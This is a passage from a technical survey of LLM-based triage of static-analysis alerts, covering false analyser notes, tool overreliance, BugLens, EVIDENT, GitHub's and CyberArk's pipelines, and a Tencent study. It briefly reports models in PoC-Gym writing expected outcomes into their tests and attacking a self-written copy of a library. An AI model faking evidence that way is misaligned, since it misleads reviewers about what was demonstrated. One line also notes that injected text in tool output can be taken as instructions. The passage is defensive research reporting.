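The rewording changed `holds here: X` to `to verify: the tool reports X`. On the main set of 83 functions, the model found 16 additional vulnerable functions and lost one. On 66 new functions, it gained ten and lost five. The first result probably overestimated the benefit because the researchers had picked the best of four methods on the same functions they used to measure its success. This is a common problem when researchers try several prompts and report the best one.

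Other simple changes didn't help much. Telling the model to quote the code before relying on a note gave an 11-point gain, but this was not significant after correcting for the number of methods tried. Printing the source line that each note cited had no effect, even though this put `return -1;` right next to the false assurance about line 12. Removing all assurances did not reduce the damage on vulnerable functions, and it lowered detection by 10 points when the notes were true.

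After the failed replication, Liu and Gao developed further methods on one set of functions and tested the best of them once on another set. In this method, a separate model call first checks each claim and quotes the line that decides it. The audit prompt then includes the confirmed notes, marks the undecided ones, and lists the refuted ones under a heading stating that the code contradicts them.

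On the test set, the check raised deepseek-chat's detection by 12 points (95% interval +5 to +19) and did not change its accuracy with relevant true notes. It raised qwen-plus's detection by 6 points (95% interval −1 to +13), which could be chance. With true notes, the share of vulnerable functions that qwen-plus found fell by 5 points after the check, which could also be chance.

The separate check's 12-point gain more than offset the loss from false assurances, which had lowered deepseek-chat's detection on the same test set by only 6 points compared with true notes, a difference that was not significant. The model therefore did better with the separate check than with true notes. In the GPAC example, the audit prompt would state that the code contradicts the claimed check for negative numbers, which almost describes the vulnerability. Such a hint would explain both the extra gain and why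 leaving out the refuted claims helped less than showing them.

However, all the false assurances in the experiment were about vulnerable functions, so a refuted one always pointed to a real vulnerability. A real analyser can also report a nonexistent check in a function that is safe for another reason, such as a caller that already excludes negative numbers. Highlighting the missing check could cause a false alarm there, so the gain may be smaller in practice.

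The method doubles the number of model calls, though the checking call only has to return a short list. A plugin could reduce this overhead by checking only assurances, which would also keep the model from refuting true concerns, as it tends to do. For some claims, the plugin could replace the second model call with a sound analyser, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* does for alarms.

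### Fabricated notes and real reports

Liu and Gao fabricated the false notes because this was the only way to be certain which notes were true and to vary them on the same function. Real errors may be harder for a model to detect. A real analyser is unlikely to mistake `return -1;` for a check on negative numbers, but it might misjudge a complicated condition that also confuses the model. Liu and Gao therefore suggest that the experiment may underestimate how readily models accept false assurances.

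The wording of the prompt may have had the opposite effect. According to the prompt, the analysis is "exact for this function's code but does not look into callers". This description gives a model good reason to accept an assurance about the function, but also a reason to discount an alarm, because the missing check might be in a caller. Some of the asymmetry may therefore come from the prompt and not from a general tendency of the models. Repeating the experiment with a prompt that described the analyser as fallible would help to settle this.

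The main set contained only functions of up to 150 lines, and the models saw each one without the rest of the project. An agent with access to that code could check more claims, but it would also have more notes to check. Nine of the eleven configurations ran without reasoning, and the other two used low reasoning effort. All the models came from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, so the results may not hold for models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

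Common analysers such as CodeQL and Semgrep also rarely state that a particular check exists. Their usual assurance is an empty report, which can be misleading too. In the manual review mentioned earlier, CodeQL raised no alerts on more code samples than were actually secure. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* also compares the results sample by sample, and finds that CodeQL was right for only 61% of them and Semgrep for 65%. A response wrapper that turns an empty report into "this code is safe" makes a false claim whenever the analyser has missed a vulnerability. A line such as `0 alerts from 497 queries` would be more accurate.

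False alarms are harmful in some tasks. In the study by Lunghi and colleagues, models made web servers unreachable by following an alert about a network address that the task required. The alert described the code correctly and was wrong only in context, so the models could not refute it by reading the code, whereas Liu and Gao's false alarms contradicted a visible line. The models in Lunghi and colleagues' study also had to produce code that satisfied the analyser, not judge whether the alert was right. Lunghi and colleagues suggest making the model either fix the code or justify from the specification why the flagged behaviour is necessary, but they did not test this.

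### Automation bias in people and models

People also rely too much on automated tools, which psychologists call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how users overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag and act on its incorrect advice. In a review summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both errors to how people divide their limited attention. This resembles Liu and Gao's explanation that an assurance gives the model a reason to stop looking.

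Wrong suggestions can greatly reduce even experts' accuracy. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced readers rated 19.8% of cases correctly, down from 79.7%, and very experienced readers rated 45.5% correctly, down from 82.3%.

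Models make similar errors with tools other than analysers. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the results that 14 models received from a web search, a code executor and a second model that summarised documents. They measured overreliance only on questions that a model could answer correctly without the tool. When the false result was plausible, the models gave up their correct answer in 56.4% of cases for web search, 33.5% for code execution and 26.8% for summaries. In a smaller test of web search that included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, the rates were between 33.3% and 40.0%, so the problem isn't limited to weak models.

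However, the models made some of these errors after noticing a problem with the result. Two Qwen models left a readable record of their reasoning. In the code-execution runs in which they adopted a false result, they mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and the correct value in 64% to 73%. Across web search and code execution, the models warned the user in only 4.2% of the answers that contained a false result. A plugin that asks the model to check a claim should therefore also verify that the final verdict agrees with the outcome of the check.

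Instructions helped only a little here too. With the ordinary prompt, six models adopted 40.2% of the code executor's false results. When told to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, they adopted 30.4%. For web search, the rate fell from 75.4% to 70.0%. Labelling a search result as unreliable had an effect of about the same size.

How a false result reaches the model also affects whether the model accepts it, but the evidence conflicts on which source is more persuasive. Yang and colleagues found that models adopted 40.2% of false calculations when the code executor returned them and only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. Roy and colleagues found the reverse in a pilot with 20 medical images, where Claude Opus 5 abandoned 1 of 13 correct answers after a false finding from a tool, but 10 of 13 after the same finding in a sentence attributed to a radiologist. Both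 comparisons changed more than the source, and the model in the medical pilot could avoid the tool's false finding by never calling the tool, so neither study shows that models generally trust tools more or less than people.

The evidence is clearer that models respond better to open failures than to plausible errors. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models in 1,920 trials with faulty tools. The models treated the fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error message and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which nothing was wrong, so some apparent detections probably reflected general suspicion. The result supports the earlier advice that an unfinished analysis should return an error rather than an empty list.

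*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compares agents that receive misleading tool feedback with matched agents that receive none, and finds that persistent errors can make agents perform worse than they would without the tool. Liu and Gao mainly compare false reports with true ones, and that comparison alone cannot show when an agent would do better without the analyser.

### Misleading context around the code

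A code-review system may give the model information besides an analyser's notes, such as the author's name or the result of an earlier scan. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) kept the code the same and changed only this context. In one test, the prompt stated that an automated security analysis had marked the function SAFE or VULNERABLE. The table shows how the results of four of the eight models on 435 pairs from PrimeVul changed when the label was VULNERABLE rather than SAFE.

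| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged | Fixed functions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | +40.9 points | +44.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28.1 points | +32.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4.3 points | +5.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | −9.3 points | −10.9 points |

The two numbers in each row are close. The label made a model more or less likely to flag code, but did not help it distinguish vulnerable functions from fixed ones. GPT-5.2 and Mistral Small 3 shifted in the opposite direction from the label. When the prompt instead stated whether the code had passed its security checks, Mistral shifted in line with the result, and its flag rate for vulnerable functions was 21.6 points higher after a failed check.

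Liu and Gao's asymmetry does not fit this pattern, because if the reports only changed how readily the model flags code, assurances and alarms would shift its answers by similar amounts. Liu and Gao suggest that the difference depends on whether the model can check the information. An alarm about a missing check gives it a line to examine, while a label such as VULNERABLE does not. This is a plausible reason for a plugin to pass on specific findings without an overall verdict. However, the two studies used different models and prompts, so a direct comparison would have to give the same models both a bare label and a specific note.

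The wording of the task can matter as much as the label. Shahriar and colleagues added a sentence saying that correctly identifying safe code prevents delays from false alarms, which lowered detection of vulnerable C and C++ functions by an average of 25 points compared with a neutral prompt. A sentence about the damage from missed vulnerabilities left detection almost unchanged. Triage prompts often stress the problems false alarms cause, so developers should test whether such wording makes their filter discard more real defects.

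An analyser's output can also include text from the analysed code, such as a comment, which the model can then treat as an instruction. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes this risk for tool results in general.

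## A comparison of who gives the verdict, the model or the analyser

Dismissing an alert requires much more evidence than confirming one. A single execution that triggers the reported error proves that the bug is real, but an alert is false only if no possible execution triggers it. Most triage systems ask a model for both verdicts in the same way. A few newer ones have the model prepare an analysis and let an analyser decide whether to dismiss the alert.

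### One execution or all of them

A model that confirms a bug can supply evidence that others can check. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) describes an agent that starts from an analyser's report, identifies the path the program has to take, and writes an input that should make it crash. If the program crashes at the reported place, the crash is evidence of the bug regardless of how the agent arrived at the input.

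Such a demonstration can also be invalid. *PoC-Gym* (2026) lists cases in which the model wrote the expected outcome directly into its test. In another case, the model was given a Java library for unpacking archives, but it wrote its own unpacking routine with the same flaw and attacked that instead of the library. A plugin should therefore check that the test runs the project's own code.

Test runs cannot provide the same kind of evidence for dismissing an alert. A single 64-bit number has 2⁶⁴ possible values, and trying them all at a billion per second would take 585 years. A sound analyser such as Eva avoids this by computing with sets of values, but a precise analysis of code as large as the Linux kernel is impractical. A model can explain in seconds why an alert looks false. The explanation may be right, but it does not rule out the bug in every execution. The best agent on the OWASP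 Benchmark discarded more than a fifth of the real vulnerabilities.

### Judging candidates and labelling functions

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis*, had a model judge cases that an analyser could not settle. The analyser, UBITect, searches the Linux kernel for variables that the code uses before giving them a value. Its fast first stage produced about 140,000 candidates. The second stage, symbolic execution, ran out of time or memory on about 53,000 of them. The researchers' system, LLift, passes such cases to GPT-4. In simplified form, this is a typical one:

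```c
count = sscanf(text, "%u.%u.%u.%u", &a, &b, &c, &d);
if (count >= 4)
    connect_to(a, b, c, d);
```

The function `sscanf` reads values from a string and returns how many it has read. If it returns at least 4, the variables `a` to `d` all have values, so the alert is false. Symbolic execution gets stuck in a loop inside `sscanf` because the string's length is unknown. GPT-4 can instead use what it has learned about the function.

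LLift splits the task into two conversations. In the first, the model extracts the condition under which the program uses the variables, in this example a result of at least 4. In the second, the model lists the variables that must have a value whenever that condition holds. LLift dismisses the alert only if the list contains every variable in question.

The researchers drew 1,000 of the unsettled cases at random. Fixed code removed 182, and GPT-4 judged the other 818. It reported 26 as bugs, of which 13 were real. The researchers also checked 300 dismissed cases and found no real bugs. At 95% confidence, there could still be up to about six real bugs among all the dismissed cases, roughly half as many as LLift found.

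LLift also recognised all 52 bugs that UBITect had found earlier, but these were simpler, because the program used the variables unconditionally. A third test used the 13 bugs that LLift had already found in the random sample. LLift found all 13 and a one-line prompt found 2, but because of how the bugs were chosen, LLift's perfect score gives little evidence about what it misses.

IRIS uses the model earlier, to label the sources and sinks for CodeQL's search. *IRIS* (Li, Dutta and Naik, 2024) gives an example from cron-utils, a Java library for schedules. The library puts an invalid schedule, which a user may have typed, into an error message. It then passes the message to a method that executes any expressions in the text. CodeQL can follow the text through the program, but it reported nothing because it didn't have that method listed as a sink. GPT-4 correctly labelled the method as a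 sink, and CodeQL then found the path.

On 120 known Java vulnerabilities, CodeQL found 27 with its own lists of sources and sinks and 55 with GPT-4's labels. Reaching 55 required both GPT-4's sources and its sinks. CodeQL found 36 with GPT-4's sources and its own sinks, and 24 with its own sources and GPT-4's sinks. A missing label can therefore hide a vulnerability, as can wrongly dismissing an alert, while an unnecessary label only adds false alarms.

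In IRIS, CodeQL determines whether a path exists, but the model gives the final verdict. Narasimhan describes IRIS as restricting the model to labelling. This leaves out IRIS's last step, in which the model reads each path that CodeQL reports and decides whether it is a real vulnerability. For cron-utils, this step removed five of eight paths, and the right one was among the three it kept.

### Structuring the model's judgement

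Li and Pei (2025), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part II*, also leave the verdict to the model but prescribe how it should reason. They observed that models tend to call code safe as soon as they see a check, even if the check doesn't always work. One of their examples works like this function:

```c
int clamp_num(int config, int num) {
    if (config == 0)
        return num;
    return num > ARR_SIZE ? ARR_SIZE : num;
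}
```

It limits `num` only if `config` is not zero. Their system, BugLens, makes the model work through such code in stages:

1. **Impact.** The model assumes that an attacker can set the suspicious value to anything and ignores all checks. If even this could do no harm, BugLens dismisses the alert. Some kernel timers, for example, overflow by design.
2. **Reachability.** The model states the conditions under which the program reaches the dangerous operation.
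3. **Checks.** It traces the value backwards and collects every piece of code that might limit it.
4. **Effects.** For each path through a check, it records when the program takes that path and which values remain possible. For `clamp_num`, `num` is at most `ARR_SIZE` if `config` is set, and unlimited otherwise.
5. **Verdict.** It combines these results. If nothing is known about `config`, the unlimited case remains and BugLens keeps the alert.

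The model must ignore the checks in the first stage so that it doesn't dismiss bugs too early. OpenAI's o3-mini discarded 5 of 22 real bugs at this stage when it could consider the checks, and none when it had to ignore them.

The main test used 251 alerts that Suture, an analyser for taint flows in operating systems, raised on Linux drivers. Only 24 were real bugs. BugLens with o3-mini kept all 24 and only nine false alarms, which raised precision from 10% to about 72%. Human reviewers had previously dismissed four of the 24 bugs as false alarms.

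Other models did much worse. The next table covers 120 alerts from the kernel's sound drivers, 22 of them real. The simple prompt contains only the question of whether the alert is correct.

| Model | Real bugs discarded, simple prompt | Real bugs discarded, BugLens | False alarms kept, simple prompt | False alarms kept, BugLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 18 | **0** | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 1 | 23 | 9 |
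| o1 | 18 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5 | 4 | 42 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 12 | 24 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 | 13 | 51 | 2 |

For the last two models, BugLens removed nearly all the false alarms but also more than half of the real bugs. The structure evidently made these models dismiss more alerts without making them better at distinguishing real bugs from false alarms. Li and Pei chose o3-mini as their main model because it did best in this comparison, and they wrote part of the guidance in response to mistakes they had seen. The result of no missed bugs is therefore probably optimistic.

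### A check that a negative number passes

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, from June 2026, opens with a bug that both an earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had dismissed. It comes from an Android sound driver. In simplified form, the code is:

```c
1  int items[16];
2  if (ucontrol->value.integer.value[0] > 16)
3      return -EINVAL;
4  int n = ucontrol->value.integer.value[0];
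5  for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
6      items[i] = ucontrol->value.integer.value[i];
```

The array `items` has 16 elements, numbered 0 to 15. The user controls everything in `ucontrol`. Line 2 rejects numbers above 16, so the loop seems to stop at element 15 at the latest.

However, `value[0]` is a 64-bit number and `n` has only 32 bits. Suppose the user supplies −(2³² − 17), which is −4,294,967,279. This is less than 16, so it passes the check in line 2. Line 4 keeps only the lowest 32 bits, which has the same effect here as adding 2³²:

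```text
-4,294,967,279 + 4,294,967,296 = 17
```

Now `n` is 17, the loop runs until `i` is 16, and line 6 writes past the end of the array. Nearly half of all negative 64-bit numbers turn into a value above 16 in this way, but no number from 0 to 16 does, so a reviewer who considers only sensible inputs will miss the bug. The six lines also don't show the type of `value[0]`, which is declared in a different file.

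### How EVIDENT reaches a verdict

EVIDENT, the system that the paper describes, has Eva decide whether the error is possible. Eva cannot analyse the entire kernel precisely, and if it analysed only these six lines it would lack the objects the driver works with. The model therefore writes a *harness*, a small program that creates these objects and calls the driver's code. The process has five steps:

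1. Fixed code converts the alert into four parts, shown below for the sound driver.
2. The model chooses a function on the call path as the starting point, looks up the definitions it needs and writes the harness.
3. Software compiles the harness together with the driver's real code and applies three checks. If one fails, the model receives the error and can revise the harness a limited number of times.
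4. Eva analyses the result, first in a quick run and then, if that finishes, in a more precise run of up to 15 minutes.
5. EVIDENT dismisses the alert only if the harness passed all the checks and Eva ruled out the reported error. Otherwise it keeps the alert, even if the analysis failed.

```text
source       *ucontrol, which the user controls
value flow   *ucontrol > n > i > items[i]
call path    snd_ctl_ioctl > ... > snd_ctl_elem_write > msm_routing_put_...
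error state  i >= 16 at the write to items[i]
```

If the harness starts near the beginning of the call path, it includes more of the kernel's checks, but the model has to set up more objects. Starting near the end is easier but skips some checks, so Eva considers inputs that the real program would have rejected. This can leave a false alarm in place but cannot hide a bug.

The core of a harness for the sound driver could look like this, with `put_cfg` as a short name for the driver function:

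```c
kctl.private_value = (unsigned long)&mc;
mc.shift = abstract_value(mc.shift);
long *v = u.value.integer.value;
for (int k = 0; k < 128; k++)
    v[k] = abstract_value(v[k]);
put_cfg(&kctl, &u);
```

The first line connects two objects, and the last calls the driver. `abstract_value` makes Eva treat a number as any value its type allows. The model chooses where to use it but cannot set the range. If it could, it might write `Frama_C_interval(0, 16)`, which covers only normal use of the driver. Eva would then correctly report that the harness has no error, and EVIDENT would wrongly discard a real bug.

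With the full range, Eva starts from every 64-bit value for `v[0]`. The driver's check removes those above 16, but negative values remain and can become any large 32-bit number in `n`. The index `i` can therefore reach 16 or more, and EVIDENT keeps the alert. The vendor's fix adds a check for negative values. With that check, `n` would lie between 0 and 16, `i` could not exceed 15, and Eva could rule out the error.

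A harness can still be wrong in ways that make a bug disappear. The three checks look for mistakes that occurred during development:

| Check | What it requires | A harness that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Input range | Each number still has its full range when the driver code starts | The model added a test that returns early if an index is too large |
| Sink reachability | Eva reaches the reported operation | An object had the wrong layout, so Eva stopped at an invalid access before the sink |
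| Path reachability | No step of the value flow is unreachable while a later one is reachable | A missing callback made the driver take a fallback route to the same sink |

The second failure is easy to mistake for a dismissal, because an analysis that never reaches an operation raises no alarm there. An empty report from an unfinished scan poses the same problem.

### The comparison on 200 kernel alerts

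The researchers tested EVIDENT on 200 alerts about Android kernel drivers, 126 from Suture and 74 from a CodeQL query. They counted 40 as real bugs and 160 as false alarms. For comparison, they ran BugLens and OpenAI's coding agent Codex on the same alerts. Codex could search the complete kernel source and abstain if it lacked evidence. In a second version, the prompt also told it to prioritise avoiding missed bugs. All four systems used GPT-5.5.

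| System | False alarms removed (of 160) | Real bugs discarded (of 40) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVIDENT | 102 | **0** | 71.0% |
| BugLens | **127** | 14 | **76.5%** |
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 73.0% |
| Codex, told to avoid misses | 123 | 11 | 76.0% |

The instruction to Codex was worthwhile, since it stopped the agent from discarding seven real bugs and added only one false alarm. But the agent still discarded more than a quarter of the real bugs. A split of 11 to 0 in EVIDENT's favour would occur by chance about 0.1% of the time, according to the method for paired results described earlier.

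EVIDENT also discarded no real bugs with three other models. It removed 98 false alarms with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 94 with GLM-5.1 and 78 with GPT-5.4 mini. BugLens discarded 14, 17 and 4 real bugs with the same models, respectively. The weaker models more often failed to write an acceptable harness. EVIDENT keeps the alert when that happens, so in this test a weaker model left more false alarms in place but did not cause EVIDENT to discard real bugs.

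BugLens had missed no bugs in its own evaluation, but the newer test used a different model and counted more alerts as real. Its labels record whether an error can occur, not whether it threatens security, so the researchers switched off BugLens's impact stage. The comparison is fair for judging whether an error can occur, but it does not measure BugLens as its developers designed it.

One of EVIDENT's successes shows what a compiler and an analyser contribute. A driver copies a user-supplied number of values into two arrays, after checking that the number does not exceed a limit. The limit and the size of the arrays are set by two different constants, both equal to 18. GPT-5.4 mini, working through BugLens, identified the need to compare the constants but never looked up their values, and it kept the false alarm. With EVIDENT, the same model wrote a suitable harness, the compiler filled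 in both values, and Eva ruled out the error.

### Giving the model more control

The researchers then changed EVIDENT's design to find out which restrictions matter, again with GPT-5.5:

| Input values | Harness checks | Verdict | False alarms removed | Real bugs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the model | No | Eva | **116** | 9 |
| Full range | No | Eva | 99 | 1 |
| Full range | Yes | Model | 98 | 4 |
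| Full range | Yes | Eva | 102 | **0** |

The rule about input values made the largest difference. When the model could choose the values, it made the ranges too narrow, and this alone caused eight of the nine losses. The harness checks prevented the loss of one more bug. They also led the model to repair faulty harnesses, so EVIDENT removed three more false alarms with them than without.

In the third version, GPT-5.5 received the alert, the harness, Eva's results and access to the source code, and gave the verdict itself. It discarded four real bugs that Eva had flagged. In three cases, it reasoned incorrectly about how C handles integers, the same kind of mistake that hides the sound driver's bug. In the fourth, it considered the reported operation safe. It also removed four fewer false alarms than Eva.

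A 4 to 0 split would occur by chance 12.5% of the time, so this experiment alone does not prove that a model's final verdict does harm. The result is more convincing alongside the losses of BugLens and Codex. Liu and Gao point out that evaluations of such systems usually measure only the end result and do not isolate how the model treats correct and incorrect evidence. This comparison comes closer to isolating that, because it kept the harnesses and Eva's output the same and changed only whether the model or the analyser gave the verdict.

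### The price of a safer dismissal

EVIDENT's accuracy is 5.5 percentage points lower than BugLens's, but accuracy counts a missed bug and an unnecessary alert as equally bad, which few security teams would accept. EVIDENT leaves a developer with 98 alerts to read, compared with 59 for BugLens. Of the 39 additional alerts, 14 are real bugs, so the developer reads fewer than two extra false alarms for each additional bug found.

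This ratio depends on how common real bugs are, and here one in five alerts was real. In the earlier example of 1,000 alerts with 50 real bugs, the same error rates would mean reading about 8.5 extra false alarms per bug saved. With only 10 real bugs, it would be about 44. This may still be worthwhile for a kernel that runs on millions of phones, but a team with little time might prefer the faster filter for minor defects.

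The researchers examined the 58 false alarms that EVIDENT kept with GPT-5.5. In 22 cases, Eva was not precise enough to use checks in the code. In 21, a simplified stand-in for a called function omitted something that made the code safe. Nine harnesses skipped a check in a calling function, and four set up an object incorrectly. Better harnesses could therefore remove many of the remaining false alarms without a better analyser.

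Running time is a practical obstacle, since each alert takes about ten minutes, mostly for Eva. Writing the harness costs about $0.50 per alert, compared with $1.20 for Codex. The researchers ran every case three times and used the majority result, which triples both the time and the cost. At ten minutes each, the 45,440 alerts from VulnSAGE's scan of GitHub projects would take a single machine 316 days. A hundred machines would need just over three days, since the cases are independent.

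The more fundamental weakness is that Eva's guarantee covers only the harness, which nobody has proved equivalent to the program. The three checks can catch narrowed inputs and skipped code, but they can miss wrong connections between objects and unjustified relations between two inputs. The path check also tests each step separately, so it does not show that any single execution passes through all of them. If such an error got through, Eva's result would give false assurance about the driver, even though Eva itself is sound.

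The test cannot exclude this, because even with no losses among 40 bugs, the true loss rate could be as high as about 7% at 95% confidence. The uncertainty is probably greater, because 39 of the bugs came from one analyser and two groups of drivers. The researchers also developed the checks on the same 200 alerts, though they used a different model and stopped changing the checks before the final evaluation. New alerts from other software would provide a stronger test.

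EVIDENT is also limited to C code, and it needs an alert with a source, a value flow, a call path and an error that Eva can check, such as an index outside an array. The system has about 18,800 lines of code, some specific to the Linux kernel. It could not have prevented most of the bug suppressions on the OWASP Benchmark either, because a variable's value does not determine whether a weak hashing algorithm is acceptable.

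### Questions that no analyser can settle

Some questions about a program depend on facts outside its code, such as whether someone has reported a flaw in the exact version of a library it uses. For such questions, *Agentic Interpretation* (Mitchell and Wang, 2026) proposes a method in which software breaks the question into small claims and records what supports or refutes each one, but the model still judges the evidence.

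Their invented example is a program that handles money transfers. It reads a request with one external library, verifies the signature with another, and passes the result to its own transfer code. The source code of the two libraries is unavailable. For each claim, the software stores the strength of the supporting and the refuting evidence separately, as none, weak or strong:

| Claim | Support / refutation at first | Support / refutation at the end |
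|---|---|---|
| The reading library returns safe objects | weak / none | weak / **strong** |
| The signature library works correctly | strong / none | strong / none |
| The signature covers everything that matters | none / weak | none / **strong** |
| The transfer code checks its input | none / strong | none / strong |
| The program rejects requests with a bad signature | strong / none | strong / none |
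| The parts are safe together | none / weak | none / **strong** |
| The program meets its security goal | none / weak | none / **strong** |

The model first does a general review of the reading library's documentation and finds nothing alarming. It then finds that the transfer code does no checks of its own and relies entirely on the objects the library returns. The software sends the model back to the first claim with this information. A more specific search turns up a security advisory about this kind of flaw, and the model revises the claims that depend on it.

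The process always ends if the number of claims is finite, because the strength of evidence can only increase. Each claim has two grades that can each rise at most twice, so seven claims allow at most 28 changes. The example takes 11. The result can still be wrong, because a model that wrongly records strong evidence cannot lower the grade in the basic version, and the order in which it examines claims can affect the outcome.

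Here too, a vulnerability is easier to confirm than to dismiss. One applicable advisory can refute the claim that a library is safe, but a search that finds no advisory gives only weak support for it, and in the example the first such search was misleading. Mitchell and Wang therefore also suggest recording how reliable each piece of evidence is, from a model's unsupported judgement up to a result that a tool or a person has checked. A plugin could use this record to block dismissals that rest only on the model's opinion.

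Mitchell and Wang have not yet built or tested the system, so it is unknown whether a model would grade evidence consistently enough for the method to work. They suggest using formal tools for the claims those tools can settle and a model for the rest. In the transfer program, an analyser could verify that a bad signature always leads to a rejection, and the model could search for advisories. How to combine a proved claim with one that rests on a model's reading of a web page is still an open problem.

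## Reports from organisations that use these pipelines

A report from an organisation that uses a model to filter an analyser's alerts can show that the pipeline runs on real code, what it costs and which bugs it found. It usually can't show how many real bugs the model discarded, because people rarely read the alerts it discards. A study at Tencent could count them because the company's reviewers had already judged every alert by hand.

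### Small tasks and ordinary code at GitHub

GitHub Security Lab, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in open-source software, regularly runs CodeQL on selected projects. To sort the alerts, it built the Taskflow Agent, which takes a model through a list of small tasks. GitHub reports finding about 30 real vulnerabilities this way within months, mostly with Claude Sonnet 3.5. The model could only fetch and search files, and CodeQL was not used again after it produced the alerts.

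Most of the work concerned GitHub Actions, which are workflows that run automatically when something happens in a project, such as an outsider proposing a change. If a workflow can access the project's secrets and executes text that the outsider supplied, the outsider can misuse that access. Whether an alert is real often depends on which event starts the workflow, because `pull_request_target` gives it privileges that `pull_request` does not.

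For alerts about injected code, the agent works through these tasks:

1. Fetch the alerts from CodeQL.
2. Record the events that start the workflow, its permissions and secrets, and whether someone has disabled it. Discard obvious false alarms.
3. Examine the text that the outsider controls. The number of a proposed change, for example, is unlikely to do harm.
4. If other workflows can call this one, look up their events and permissions too.
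5. Check the notes for gaps, write a report, check the report and open an issue for a person to review.

Each task starts with an empty context and stores its notes in a database, with file names and line numbers as evidence. The team chose this design because models skipped steps or ignored instructions when given several tasks at once. Ordinary code also loops through the alerts, so the model can't overlook one in a long list.

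At first, the model read the triggering events from the workflow file. It sometimes recorded only some of them, or was inconsistent about whether a trigger gives privileges. A program can look up both facts, so the team moved these checks into tools on an MCP server. Ordinary code also queries GitHub to check whether the workflow is disabled. The model still does the work that is hard to express as a rule, such as recognising a custom check that lets only maintainers start the workflow. GitHub says the results are much more consistent but gives no figures.

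If a report lacks information or contradicts itself, the agent rejects the alert, because the team takes gaps as a sign of a failed step or an invented fact. This rule is risky because a failed file download could be enough to suppress a real bug. EVIDENT instead keeps the alert when a step fails.

The agent can also read the reasons people gave for dismissing earlier alerts in the same project. In one case, a note about a custom permission check led it to dismiss a similar alert. These reasons contain project-specific knowledge that general rules lack, but a wrong or outdated reason could now cause the agent to dismiss many alerts instead of one.

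The team was more cautious with alerts about cross-site scripting in JavaScript. The model lists what makes the flagged code exploitable and what prevents an attack, and it labels suspected false alarms "FP" in an issue that people can still read.

GitHub's researchers review every report before they send it to a project. The company does not state how many alerts the agent processed, how many it dismissed or how many of its reports the reviewers rejected. The 30 vulnerabilities alone are not enough to calculate the method's precision or recall.

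### What a discard rate hides

CyberArk, a security company, published more figures on its own blog about Vulnhalla, its open-source tool for filtering CodeQL alerts. The company has a commercial interest in a good result. Kosman (2025), in *Vulnhalla*, reports that two days of work and less than $80 led to seven vulnerabilities with entries in the public CVE catalogue, including one each in the Linux kernel, FFmpeg and Redis.

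Vulnhalla gives the model the alert and the whole function containing the flagged line, and the model can request more code. Running a new CodeQL query for each request took about two and a half minutes. At one request per alert, the 46,589 alerts on FFmpeg alone would have taken 81 days of computing. The tool now extracts the positions of all functions, global variables, macros and data structures once, stores them in a table and finds an entry in about three seconds.

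In Kosman's test, ChatGPT 5.1 confirmed a false CodeQL alert even though it saw the complete program. The program reads up to 16 characters, adds an end marker and copies the result into a 17-byte array, so the result always fits. CodeQL warns about the copy because its length depends on the source and not on the destination. ChatGPT confirmed the alert because the code does match the suspicious pattern, but dismissed it when the prompt made it first work out the sizes of both buffers and what limits them. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how much such questions help in general. Someone also has to write suitable questions for each CodeQL rule.

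Kosman then ran 14 rules on 100 popular C projects. Adding up the published results gives these totals:

| Rules | Alerts | Kept by the model | Confirmed as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rules on careless use of `scanf` | 633 | 204 | 136 |
| The other twelve | 2,019 | 238 | 8 |
| All | 2,652 | 442 | 144 |

The two `scanf` rules account for nearly all the real alerts. They look for a missing check of the function's result or a missing limit on the length of the formatted input it reads. Under the other twelve rules, a developer would have to read about 30 of the remaining alerts to find a real one. Alerts counted as real if they were correct, even though some of the flagged code was never called or belonged to tests.

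CyberArk advertises a false-positive reduction of up to 96%, but this figure is the share of alerts that the model discarded, whether or not they were false. The 96% matches the result for a rule about operator precedence, where the model kept 1 of 25 alerts, and the one it kept was a false positive. Kosman reports no check of the 2,210 discarded alerts.

### Alerts with known answers at Tencent

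In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) could count the lost bugs. Tencent, a large Chinese technology company, scans every code change with its own analyser, BkCheck. A developer reads each alert, and a second person rereads those the developer considers false. The five employees whom the researchers interviewed said each reading takes about ten minutes.

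The dataset has 433 alerts from the company's advertising software, 105 real and 328 false. They concern null pointers, out-of-range array indexes and divisions by zero. The researchers left out alerts with missing context or an unresolved verdict, which probably made the task easier. Before this selection, more than 90% of the alerts were false.

They tested four models with several kinds of prompt and with two systems that add program analysis, LLM4SA and LLM4PFA. LLM4SA collects the code that the flagged lines depend on. LLM4PFA extracts the conditions along the reported path and has an agent work out whether any execution can satisfy them all. Several of the researchers had developed LLM4PFA, so they had a stake in the comparison. Each verdict was the majority result of three runs. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

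| Model | False alarms removed (of 328), plain prompt → LLM4PFA | Real bugs discarded (of 105), plain prompt → LLM4PFA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 85 → 309 | 18 → **13** |
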